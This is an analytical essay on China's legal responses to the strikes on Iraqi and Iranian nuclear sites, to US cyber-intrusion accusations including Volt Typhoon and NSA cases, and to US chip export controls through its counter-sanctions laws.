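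## China's legal case against strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran

China's letters about Japan concerned an intervention that had not happened. Israel and the United States have actually bombed nuclear sites and defended the attacks at the United Nations, where China has had to respond. These strikes are the closest real precedent for disabling a rival's technology programme, because the attackers acted largely on fear of what the programmes would later produce.

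### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft wrecked Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, called the raid self-defence and claimed a right to act the same way again. Ireland's representative told the UN Security Council that this was "deeply worrying". ASEAN's foreign ministers, in a statement read to the Council, called the raid a serious violation of the UN Charter.

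On 19 June all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including China and the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), according to the Council's voting record (1981). The resolution condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". It noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Iraq had also accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, and the agency had testified that these were working. Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, affirmed every state's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

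Washington's legal reasoning went further than its vote required. Just Security quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack". The US government also said that the capacity to injure or even destroy another state could not by itself justify defensive force, which is close to what China says now.

The resolution had little practical effect, since it imposed no sanctions and Israel never paid compensation. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and hardly any government protested. Some lawyers see that silence as a sign of growing tolerance for such raids. The silence is weak evidence, since Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

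### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and missile sites on 13 June 2025. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, explained the attack in a letter that Israel's ambassador sent to the Council (Danon, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that Iran had sped up secret work on a bomb, planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and had fired hundreds at Israel in April and October 2024. He called the threat "existential and imminent" and the operation a last resort, launched in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The letter does not mention Article 51.

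American aircraft struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The United States cited Article 51 in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). It claimed to act in collective self-defence of Israel and to protect its own interests, with force "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". It described the strikes as part of a long armed conflict and said that Iran's refusal to negotiate in good faith had exhausted peaceful measures. It did not claim in the letter that an Iranian attack was imminent.

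China condemned both Israel and the United States for striking Iran. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised Israel at a Security Council meeting on the first day of the Israeli strikes, according to CGTN's *China's UN envoy condemns Israel's violation of Iran's sovereignty* (2025). After the American strikes, Fu (2025), in *Remarks on Iran*, said that China "strongly condemns" the bombing of facilities under IAEA safeguards, and that diplomatic means "have not been exhausted". He asked members to support a draft resolution from Russia, China and Pakistan calling for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. In Vienna the next day, China's representative to the IAEA, Li Song, made the same complaint about the bombing of safeguarded sites, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

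On 24 June, the day the fighting stopped, Fu blamed Washington for the nuclear crisis itself, because it had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. He said some Council members were trying to justify the strikes by accusing Iran of breaking its non-proliferation duties (Xinhua, 2025).

The legal dispute then moved to sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 arrangements to bring back the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran. On 26 September 2025 China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which lost by four votes to nine. The sanctions returned, and China and Russia have since called the reimposition invalid.

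### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Washington's stated aims now included destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy as well as preventing it from getting nuclear weapons, according to a statement by the State Department's legal adviser, Rubinstein, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

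Both attackers told the Council on 10 March that they were defending themselves. The American *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) cites attacks by Iran and its proxies since 1979 and says that any judgment of how imminent the threat was must take account of that history. Israel's letter, quoted in Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026), argues that Israel could not wait because Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were about to become too advanced for it to defend itself against them. The Israeli military's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) adds that the operation did not start a war, because Iran had been waging one against Israel for years.

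China and Russia requested an emergency Council meeting on the first day, calling the strikes an "unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression", according to Security Council Report (2026). Fu's own speech was milder than his June speech. In *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East*, Fu (2026) said China was "deeply concerned" and found it "shocking" that the strikes had come during talks. By 7 April he was calling them "illegal military actions".

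### The steps of China's argument

Chinese diplomats have not set out their whole case in one place. In his two main speeches, Fu never says that Iran had made no armed attack, or that none was imminent. His conclusion that the strikes broke the Charter depends on both points, because without them Israel could claim self-defence. Iran's ambassador made the first point in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), writing that Article 51 allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs.

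**No armed attack.** Israel's best answer is that Iran did attack it, with missiles in April and October 2024 and for years through Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. But each missile attack had ended months before the June 2025 strikes, and Iran had presented each as retaliation for Israeli strikes. Force used after an attack is over is normally a reprisal, which the Charter forbids. Israel and the United States answer this by treating those attacks and everything since as one continuous conflict. If that were enough, a government that had once fought a neighbour could bomb it years later without new justification. The existence of an armed conflict decides which rules govern the fighting, but a state still needs a self-defence justification to start a new round. The argument is weaker still for the 2026 strikes, which came eight months after a ceasefire.

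The American claim of collective self-defence fails if Israel had no right of self-defence. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, the victim must also have asked for help. The June 2025 letter mentions only "close coordination" with Israel, but Rubinstein's April 2026 statement says Israel had asked for help.

**The threat was not imminent.** Even the looser American and British test concerns the last chance to stop an expected attack. Sa'ar described a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, which would come earlier and is much less certain. In March 2025 US intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Defenders of the strikes reply that a nuclear attack leaves no time to respond, and that a country as small as Israel cannot wait to be sure. This is the most serious objection to the Chinese position, but it is an argument for changing the rule, because it would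 make almost any hostile state's weapons programme a lawful target. The United States rejected this argument in 1981.

China generally takes a stricter view than Washington or London of when a state may use force in self-defence. In a 2005 paper on UN reform, it opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51 and said that the Security Council should decide whether an urgent threat exists. Fu said little about imminence in 2025 and 2026. This avoided a debate that could have embarrassed Beijing, because five months after the June strikes it announced in advance when it would claim self-defence against Japan.

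**Sites under safeguards.** Here Fu followed Resolution 487. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran cited the resolution directly. The parallel is imperfect because the IAEA vouched for Iraq's compliance in 1981, whereas its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. China was one of three members to vote against that finding. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power reactor needed. But breaking a safeguards agreement does not make a country a lawful target. The IAEA can report the breach to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. China's argument about the damage to inspections is also sound, because a government that expects its declared sites to be bombed has less reason to declare them.

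A further argument is that diplomacy had not been exhausted. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days after Israel's first strikes in June 2025, and the 2026 attack came during talks. The talks might have failed anyway, and Washington says that Iran was stalling. But a government that claims force was its only remaining option has to explain why it was still negotiating. This argument is secondary, because even if diplomacy fails completely, a state has no right to use force against another that has not attacked and is not about to.

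On 7 April 2026 Fu said that the United States and Israel had acted "without authorization from the Security Council", according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council's actions must not grant license to use of force* (2026). Neither government had claimed to have it. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed to past UN resolutions that Iran had ignored, AFP's *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reported. Those resolutions imposed sanctions but did not authorise force, and a single member cannot appoint itself to enforce them. Critics can fairly answer that China's own veto helps to ensure that the Council will never authorise force against Iran. The drafters of the Charter accepted that consequence when they gave five countries a veto, and the United States uses its own veto to protect Israel.

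### Who agrees with China

Many others share China's view that the June 2025 strikes on Iran were unlawful, including most academic lawyers who wrote about them. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Iran, said at its July summit that the strikes violated international law. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and called Iran the main source of instability in the region, but few of them explained how Israel's attack met the legal test for self-defence.

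Opinion on the 2026 war looks similar. *Just Security* published *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, whose author had helped to draft earlier American letters of this kind. A later article in *Just Security* found that Washington had not shown an armed attack by Iran on the United States or Israel, and called the claim of an ongoing conflict a "red herring". *Israel, U.S. stiff-arm U.N. during emergency Security Council meeting* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and many governments urged a halt to the attacks.

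The opposing case has come mainly from the governments involved and their supporters. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, defends the February strikes as lawful pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

### How the Council voted

Votes in the Council have followed a different pattern from legal opinion:

| Date | Draft | For, against, abstaining | China |
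|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 1981 | Condemn Israel's raid on Osirak | 15, 0, 0 | For |
| 26 September 2025 | Delay the return of sanctions on Iran (China and Russia) | 4, 9, 2 | For |
| 11 March 2026 | Demand that Iran stop attacking Gulf states and Jordan | 13, 0, 2 | Abstained |
| 11 March 2026 | Call for a ceasefire, blaming nobody (Russia) | 4, 2, 9 | For |
| 7 April 2026 | Encourage defensive escorts in the Strait of Hormuz (Bahrain) | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed |

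Iran had answered the February strikes by firing at American bases and other targets in neighbouring countries. The first resolution of 11 March, Resolution 2817, condemned Iran's attacks but did not mention the American and Israeli ones, which is why China and Russia abstained, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations* (2026) reported that the resolution had a record 135 co-sponsors. China let it pass, but its representative said that day that the war had "neither legitimacy nor legal basis", according to Caribbean Net Roundup's *UN Security Council adopts resolution condemning Iran's attacks in the Gulf* (2026).

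*Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), published on the German-based law forum Verfassungsblog, objects that nobody can judge a use of force without considering the force that preceded it. That supports China's complaint about the resolution's text. But Gulf states had not joined the attack on Iran in February, and even a state acting in self-defence may not fire at civilians in third countries. A government could co-sponsor the resolution and still think the original strikes unlawful.

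China's side gathered little support even for the Russian draft, which condemned attacks on civilians, called for negotiations and assigned no blame. Members could have voted for it without accepting the legal argument, but only Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia did, according to The Week (2026). Britain and France abstained. Critics said Moscow lacked the moral authority to propose it while fighting its own war, and the association hurt China's case.

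China had more success in blocking Bahrain's draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed to shipping. The draft would have "strongly encouraged" countries to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant vessels. Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the other Gulf monarchies and Jordan helped to prepare it. Fu said that the draft's wording was "highly susceptible to misinterpretation or even abuse" and that the Council "must not provide the legal veneer for unauthorized military operations".

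Although the draft did not authorise the war, the precedents Beijing had in mind make the fear more reasonable. In 2003 Washington built its case against Iraq on old resolutions, an episode that PLA writers studied closely. In 2011 China abstained on a resolution to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign under that resolution helped to bring down the government. China can use its veto to block Council language that a Western government might later cite, even when it cannot win support for language of its own.

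Fu later told the General Assembly that the veto had helped produce a ceasefire, according to Xinhua's *Chinese veto of Hormuz draft resolution helps de-escalate Iran tensions* (2026). The ceasefire did follow within days, but he offered no evidence that the vote caused it, and the ceasefire did not last. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) records an emergency session after American and Iranian forces resumed fighting despite a peace deal. The Council has never condemned the strikes of 2025 or 2026, and it will not, because the United States can veto any resolution that does.

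China has also tried to take Iran's nuclear programme off the UN Security Council's agenda. In June 2026 China and Russia argued that the Council had already ended its consideration of the issue. Other members put the matter to a procedural vote, where the veto does not apply, and the meeting went ahead, Global Times' *Threats of force or imposition of war* (2026) reported. In September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

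### China's interests in Iran

Beijing has a stake in the outcome, although it presents itself as an impartial defender of the Charter. China buys most of Iran's oil exports, usually at a discount, and signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with Tehran in 2021. It supplied research reactors to the nuclear centre at Isfahan, one of the sites the United States bombed, before ending most of its nuclear help in the late 1990s. In 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of supplying chemicals for Iranian missile fuel. Israel justified its attack partly by Iran's missiles, so if the accusation is correct, Chinese firms contributed to the danger that China's diplomats played down.

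Opponents can easily point to these ties in reply, though it is hard to show that the ties lost China votes. The governments that abstained on the Russian draft had other reasons to do so, including their alliances with Washington. China has also not always sided with Iran. Between 2006 and 2010 it voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. It trades far more with the Gulf monarchies than with Iran, which probably explains why it let Resolution 2817 pass. After the April veto, Fu told the General Assembly that China "does not go along with Iran's attacks on Gulf states", but the veto had still set China against all six monarchies.

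Whether any of this counts as legal warfare depends on who applies the term. The diplomats' speeches do not use it, and the PLA manuals of 2004 to 2015 appeared too early to cover these strikes. A PLA instructor could easily classify the speeches as a legal strike on the United States, since they accuse it of breaking the law, but that would be a label added afterwards to ordinary diplomacy. In this dispute, the charge of lawfare came from Washington, whose letter of March 2026 says that Iran calls every defensive response illegal as part of a "cynical lawfare strategy" to support its military operations.

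## Cyberattack accusations: contesting who did it and which law applies

Cyber operations leave more room for argument than the bombing of Iran, where nobody disputed which air forces were responsible. A government accused of a cyber operation can deny both that it was involved and that the operation broke any rule. Chinese officials make both denials when Washington accuses them of hacking. They also make their own accusations against American agencies, with technical reports, named suspects and police rewards. Washington used most of these methods first. For example, in 2014 it indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies.

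### Attribution and the threshold for an attack

Investigators usually begin with technical traces, such as the malicious code, the servers that controlled it and the hours when the intruders worked. Any of these can mislead. Hackers route their traffic through strangers' machines and copy one another's tools, including tools that have leaked from intelligence agencies. Governments often have better evidence from intercepted communications or informants, but they seldom publish it.

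The accuser must then show that the hackers belonged to a state or acted under its direction or control. In August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. According to Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, the Justice Department said that a company in Nanjing ran both platforms and that its customers included China's civilian intelligence service and the PLA. Having the PLA as a customer does not prove that the PLA ordered a particular intrusion. Dakota Cary, a China analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said in the same report that the number of firms selling specialised hacking services had grown very rapidly over the past decade. In October the US National Security Agency (NSA) joined a further advisory about "Chinese Government-linked" hackers (NSA 2026), a term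 that can mean much less than the direction or control that the law requires.

States also disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an armed attack, which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. Bret White, a US Marine Corps lawyer, reviews the proposed tests in *Reordering the Law for a China World Order* (2021). A test based on the weapon's physical character would probably exclude computer code. A test based on the target would treat any intrusion into critical infrastructure as an armed attack, and critics object that the United States would then already be at war with China and Russia. The most widely discussed test is based on the effects, especially death and destruction, but lawyers applying it to the same facts reach different answers. Another test depends on whether the intruder intended irreversible disruption or physical damage to a computer system with a physical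 component. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, confirmed that the United States applies its broad view of self-defence to cyberspace.

Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has actually broken international law, so a government that doubts who carried out an intrusion, or whether it was unlawful, has a reason not to join in. An accused state can therefore gain a good deal by raising either doubt, without proving its innocence.

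### China's published positions

*China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) accepts that the UN Charter applies online, including its rules on sovereign equality, the use of force and non-intervention. In December 2021 the government published a more detailed paper on sovereignty. *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page kept by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reproduces its main passages. The paper calls sovereignty in cyberspace legally binding and lists "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state among the acts that may violate it.

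Beijing is not alone in holding this strict rule. The African Union took a similar view of unauthorised access in 2024. France, Germany and the Netherlands also treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, though they differ on how serious the intrusion must be. Britain disagrees and holds that an intrusion is not unlawful merely because it infringes another state's sovereignty. American officials have said that not every intrusion into a foreign network is unlawful. The Chinese paper argues from state practice, claiming that "all States have extended sovereignty to cyberspace" (Chinese government, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*). States do regulate networks on their own territory, but that does not show that they regard foreign spying on those networks as illegal, and most of them spy on foreign networks themselves.

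China's own spying is the obvious difficulty for Beijing. Jordan Foley, a US Navy lawyer, complains in the Lieber Institute's *Multi-Domain Legal Warfare* (2024) that Beijing requires companies to keep Chinese data in China while it harvests data from other countries. If the Chinese rule is right, the intrusions that Washington attributes to Beijing are unlawful. The December paper adds that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for cyber activities that undermine national security. By that standard, Beijing could be at fault for tolerating the Nanjing company even if it never gave the company orders.

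The ministry has said much less about how a victim may respond. Since it accepts the Charter's ban on force, it can hardly deny that Article 51 applies too, but it has not said what kind of cyber operation would be an armed attack. In its October 2021 paper, it does not mention countermeasures. It asks states to approach the law of armed conflict and the law governing resort to force "with prudence" so that cyberspace does not become "a new battlefield". It also wants new legal instruments written for cyberspace.

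Beijing has taken part in UN talks on these questions for more than a decade. In 2013 and 2015, expert groups that included China agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. A later group failed to agree on a report in 2017, mainly because of disputes over self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. In 2021 China joined another report, which noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflicts and that recalling its principles does not encourage conflict.

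The talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which covers threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries (Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026)). It held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements (namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to develop a shared understanding of how humanitarian law protects civilians and their data (CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026)).

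China submitted a new paper, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that "the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken", without saying by whom. The ministry declares that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, which resembles a voluntary norm that UN members endorsed in 2015. The paper still does not address self-defence, countermeasures or the law of armed conflict. Its main addition is "digital sovereignty", which the ministry presents as a new principle after cyber sovereignty (*China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026)) and which includes every country's right to choose its own path of AI development.

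### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

White thinks China gains from leaving the law unclear. He was answering Orde Kittrie, an American law professor who argued that Beijing refused to apply the law of armed conflict to cyberspace so that its forces would be free to attack targets that American forces must spare. White doubts this would work, since a state is better placed to justify retaliating against an armed attack the more it accepts that law. He sees an advantage in unpredictability, because opponents who don't know which rules China will follow may hesitate, and their citizens may come to fear Chinese cyberattacks and oppose a confrontation. He cites Kittrie's warning that such attacks might kill hundreds of Americans as a sign that the strategy is working, because nobody had publicly linked any cyber operation to a death.

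EU Cyber Direct's *In theory, China* reports that Chinese delegates themselves give a different explanation. They say that an agreement on when a cyberattack justifies force would presuppose cyber conflict and in effect legitimise it. They are partly worried about the United States, whose officials say they may answer a cyberattack with conventional weapons. An agreed threshold would make such a response easier to justify.

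Julian Ku, an American law professor, predicted much of this in *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum Will Shape...* (2017). He argued that China had legal views despite its reticence, because it had long read the Charter strictly, with only a narrow exception for self-defence. He expected Beijing to use that reading to win support from other countries and to criticise and deter American cyber operations.

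The record supports Ku and the delegates more than White. White relied on Kittrie's claim that China had returned in 2015 to denying that international law applied at all. Chinese delegates reportedly tried that April to delete the passages on international law, but a few months later China agreed to a report that contained them. The 2021 papers, which appeared after White's article, are fairly precise about sovereignty. Beijing is clear about rules that would restrain an intruder but vague about those that would let the victim retaliate. That pattern suits a government that expects to be weaker than the United States in an exchange of attacks. It also suits one that hacks a great deal and would rather its victims had few lawful responses. White's theory is also hard to test, because he could read either a clear statement or a vague one as strategy. Several Western governments have declined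 to fix thresholds too.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had penetrated utility and transport networks in the United States and Guam, as Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) recounts. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined the warning. Microsoft published its own findings the same day and named the group Volt Typhoon. The hackers used little malware, instead logging in with stolen credentials and using the administrative tools already on the machines, which made them hard to distinguish from staff.

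In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They judged that it was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, mainly because water and power systems hold little that a spy would want. By contrast, Salt Typhoon, another group that Washington attributes to China, broke into American telecommunications companies and gained access to sensitive communications.

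The agencies published enough detail about the group's techniques for network owners to look for them, and private security companies independently found the same activity. But the public advisories did not include the intelligence that tied the hackers to the Chinese state. Chinese officials could fairly point out this gap. They could also note that most of the companies involved are American and many sell to the US government.

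Beijing went beyond that criticism in April 2024, when China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a government body, published the first of three reports on the case with the Chinese security company 360. The centre claimed that samples from the American warning shared network addresses with a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power, and that US agencies had invented a state sponsor to frighten Congress into larger budgets. In July it added that the agencies wanted to protect their power to conduct warrantless surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress had renewed that April. In October it suggested that American intelligence had staged the intrusions itself. It cited Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017, which can disguise code and contains text in Chinese and other languages.

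This is pure counter-framing, presenting China as the victim of a fraud and its accuser as the hacker. The reports' technical arguments are weak. Shared addresses prove little, because unrelated hackers often rent or hijack the same servers. ThreatMon and Trellix, two security companies whose research the centre cited, said that it had misrepresented their work. The leak showed that the CIA could disguise code, but not that it had done so here, and the tool has little bearing on intruders who used hardly any code of their own. The centre also claimed that more than 50 foreign experts shared its doubts, but named none of them.

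The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a Geneva meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, Beijing was denying the operation in public while using it in private to deter Washington.

China's standard reply has changed little since. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian as saying, after the domain seizures of August 2026, that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". Beijing finds it harder to blame American budget politics when other countries make the charge. *Cyber menu 2025*, by Estonia's state cyber agency RIA, notes that the Czech Republic attributed an attack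 on its foreign ministry to the Chinese group APT31 in May 2025.

### The university, the Winter Games and the time centre

In September 2022 the virus centre and 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aviation and military research. They blamed Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, and said it had used 41 kinds of tools and stolen large amounts of data over several years. They said almost all the activity took place during office hours on the American east coast and paused on American public holidays. They also matched most of the tools to NSA programs that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017.

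Western companies use the same kinds of evidence against Chinese and Russian hackers, and the charge is plausible, since foreign military research is an ordinary target for the NSA. But anyone could have used the tools after they leaked, so they are weaker evidence of who carried out any later intrusion. In a 2024 study for SentinelOne, Cary found that Chinese accusations against Washington generally lacked the technical analysis needed to check them. Until 2023, he wrote, they mostly recycled leaked American documents, and after that the authorities often released only allegations through state media. The university reports contain more detail, but neither the centre nor 360 released enough raw data for outsiders to confirm the attribution. Washington has neither confirmed nor denied the charge.

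The next big case had less evidence. The virus centre reported that the information systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin had faced more than 270,000 attacks from abroad, most from American addresses. On 15 April 2025 the Harbin police named three people as NSA officers and offered rewards for information about them. They also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. State media said the NSA had also sent coded signals to activate back doors in Microsoft Windows.

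The number of attacks is almost no help in identifying who was behind them, because automated scanning reaches any large public event and much of it comes from rented American servers. The police published no malware or network records that would tie the three people to an intrusion, and nothing to support the claim about Windows. 360, which worked on the investigation, made a weaker claim than the police, telling Global Times only that the tracing had "identified clues pointing to" the NSA unit and relevant personnel. The notice may still have some effect, since the three would be unwise to visit China or a country likely to hand them over. American indictments of Chinese hackers work in the same way and also rarely lead to a trial. Chinese police have issued similar notices for alleged hackers in Taiwan.

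On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of infiltrating the National Time Service Center, the institute in Xi'an that generates and broadcasts China's standard time. Power grids, banks and communications networks depend on such a signal. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to get into employees' phones. It then allegedly used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and in 2023 and 2024 deployed 42 tools against its internal networks. The ministry said the NSA's aims included preparing to sabotage the high-precision timing system.

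China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis with a timeline and descriptions of the tools. It gave outside researchers much more to examine than the Harbin notice did, and Cary's criticism applies to it less well. The analysis compared one tool to DanderSpritz, an NSA program from the Shadow Brokers leak. The resemblance is consistent with the accusation, but DanderSpritz's code had been public since 2017. The sabotage claim depends on inferring purpose from access, as does Washington's claim about Volt Typhoon. Outsiders cannot fully check either inference without evidence that the accusers have not released.

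The two governments now accuse each other of nearly the same act. In August 2026 Lin said that the NSA had been "pre-positioning" the capability to disrupt the time centre, and complained that Washington had never responded. American agencies use the same term about Volt Typhoon. Both intrusions, if they happened as described, would be unlawful on China's reading of sovereignty, while on the American reading either might be lawful espionage until it caused damage. Beijing has not called the time centre intrusion an armed attack or claimed a right to use force in reply. This fits its stated wish to keep the law of war out of cyberspace, and avoids a standard that Washington could apply to Volt Typhoon.

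### Accusations about AI

Chinese accusations involving AI companies have so far been about spying and disruption of service. In January 2025 the AI company DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The Chinese security company QiAnXin traced password-guessing attempts to American IP addresses, and state media stressed the American origin. QiAnXin also identified two botnets, networks of hijacked devices of a kind that criminals rent out, so the traffic did not indicate that a government was responsible.

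The most relevant accusation of 2026 concerns a group that Chinese researchers call NightEagle. An unnamed expert told Feng that the group had targeted Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and large language models since 2023, mainly to steal information, and was particularly interested in AI for aerospace. At one organisation the theft of emails from key accounts lasted nearly a year. As China's language-model industry grew, the expert said, the group began sustained attacks on sectors using these models. Feng presents this as hacking from the United States.

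QiAnXin had described the group publicly in July 2025. It published technical indicators, reported what it believed was a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and placed the hackers in North America because they worked when it was night in China. Microsoft said at the time that its investigation had found no new vulnerability. Working hours can suggest a region but cannot identify an agency, and the 2026 account adds no evidence that identifies one. If the NSA was responsible, the intrusions would violate sovereignty as China defines it, but few Western lawyers would call the theft of emails a use of force.

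Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more careful in September 2026. Writing in a journal of China's internet regulator, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used the models against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Martin adds that Chen said nothing about China's own use of AI in hacking. Documents leaked earlier in the year appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

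A week earlier, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of copying capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies said that the companies had gained unauthorised access and broken the American firms' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, dismissed "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance.

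The American advisory makes a weak case against the Chinese state. Breaking a company's terms of use is not in itself a breach of international law by a state, and being aware of such activity is not the same as directing or controlling it. But Beijing's own 2021 paper would bar China from knowingly tolerating the activity if it undermined American national security, as Washington says it does.

The July 2026 position paper leaves open how Beijing would classify an attack on an AI company. Its list of infrastructure that no state may sabotage includes energy, finance, public services and the defence industry, but not AI laboratories or computing centres. The list only gives examples, though, and a computing centre that served a bank or a weapons maker would probably fall within it. Beijing could also argue that sabotaging a civilian laboratory violated China's right to choose its own path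 in AI. China proposed that right, and other states have not agreed to it as law. The older rules on sovereignty and non-intervention would give Beijing a stronger argument if it could show who carried out the attack.

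## Chip controls and sanctions: laws that punish compliance with foreign measures

No government has admitted to sabotaging a Chinese AI laboratory, but since 2022 the United States has openly tried to slow China's AI industry through export controls. That October the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, so they can stop a South Korean factory from supplying a Chinese customer. Beijing challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it has put far more effort into its own laws penalising companies that obey foreign restrictions on China.

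### The counter-sanctions laws

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its Blocking Rules on 9 January 2021. They cover foreign measures that keep Chinese companies from trading with a third country, such as an American threat to punish a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil. According to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026), a company affected by such a measure must report it to the ministry within 30 days. Officials from several ministries then judge whether the measure is an "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign law. If they find that it is, the Commerce Ministry can order people and companies in China not to comply. A company may ask for an exemption. A Chinese firm that loses money because someone obeyed the blocked measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

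The third-country condition limits how the rules apply to chips. They do not cover an American law that forbids an American company to sell to China, which is an ordinary export ban. They arguably cover a restriction on the South Korean factory, because it interferes with trade between a Chinese buyer and a third country. Even then, an order would bind only people and companies in China, so it could not make the factory deliver.

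The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It targets foreigners who help design or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China. Officials may freeze their assets in China, forbid Chinese parties to deal with them and refuse them entry. In March 2025 the State Council added provisions specifying which assets officials can freeze, including company shares and intellectual property.

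The Commerce Ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it accuses of harming Chinese firms or national security. It can stop a listed company from trading with China or investing there, and bar its staff from entering the country. In 2023 it listed Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they were made, and that had examined Huawei's.

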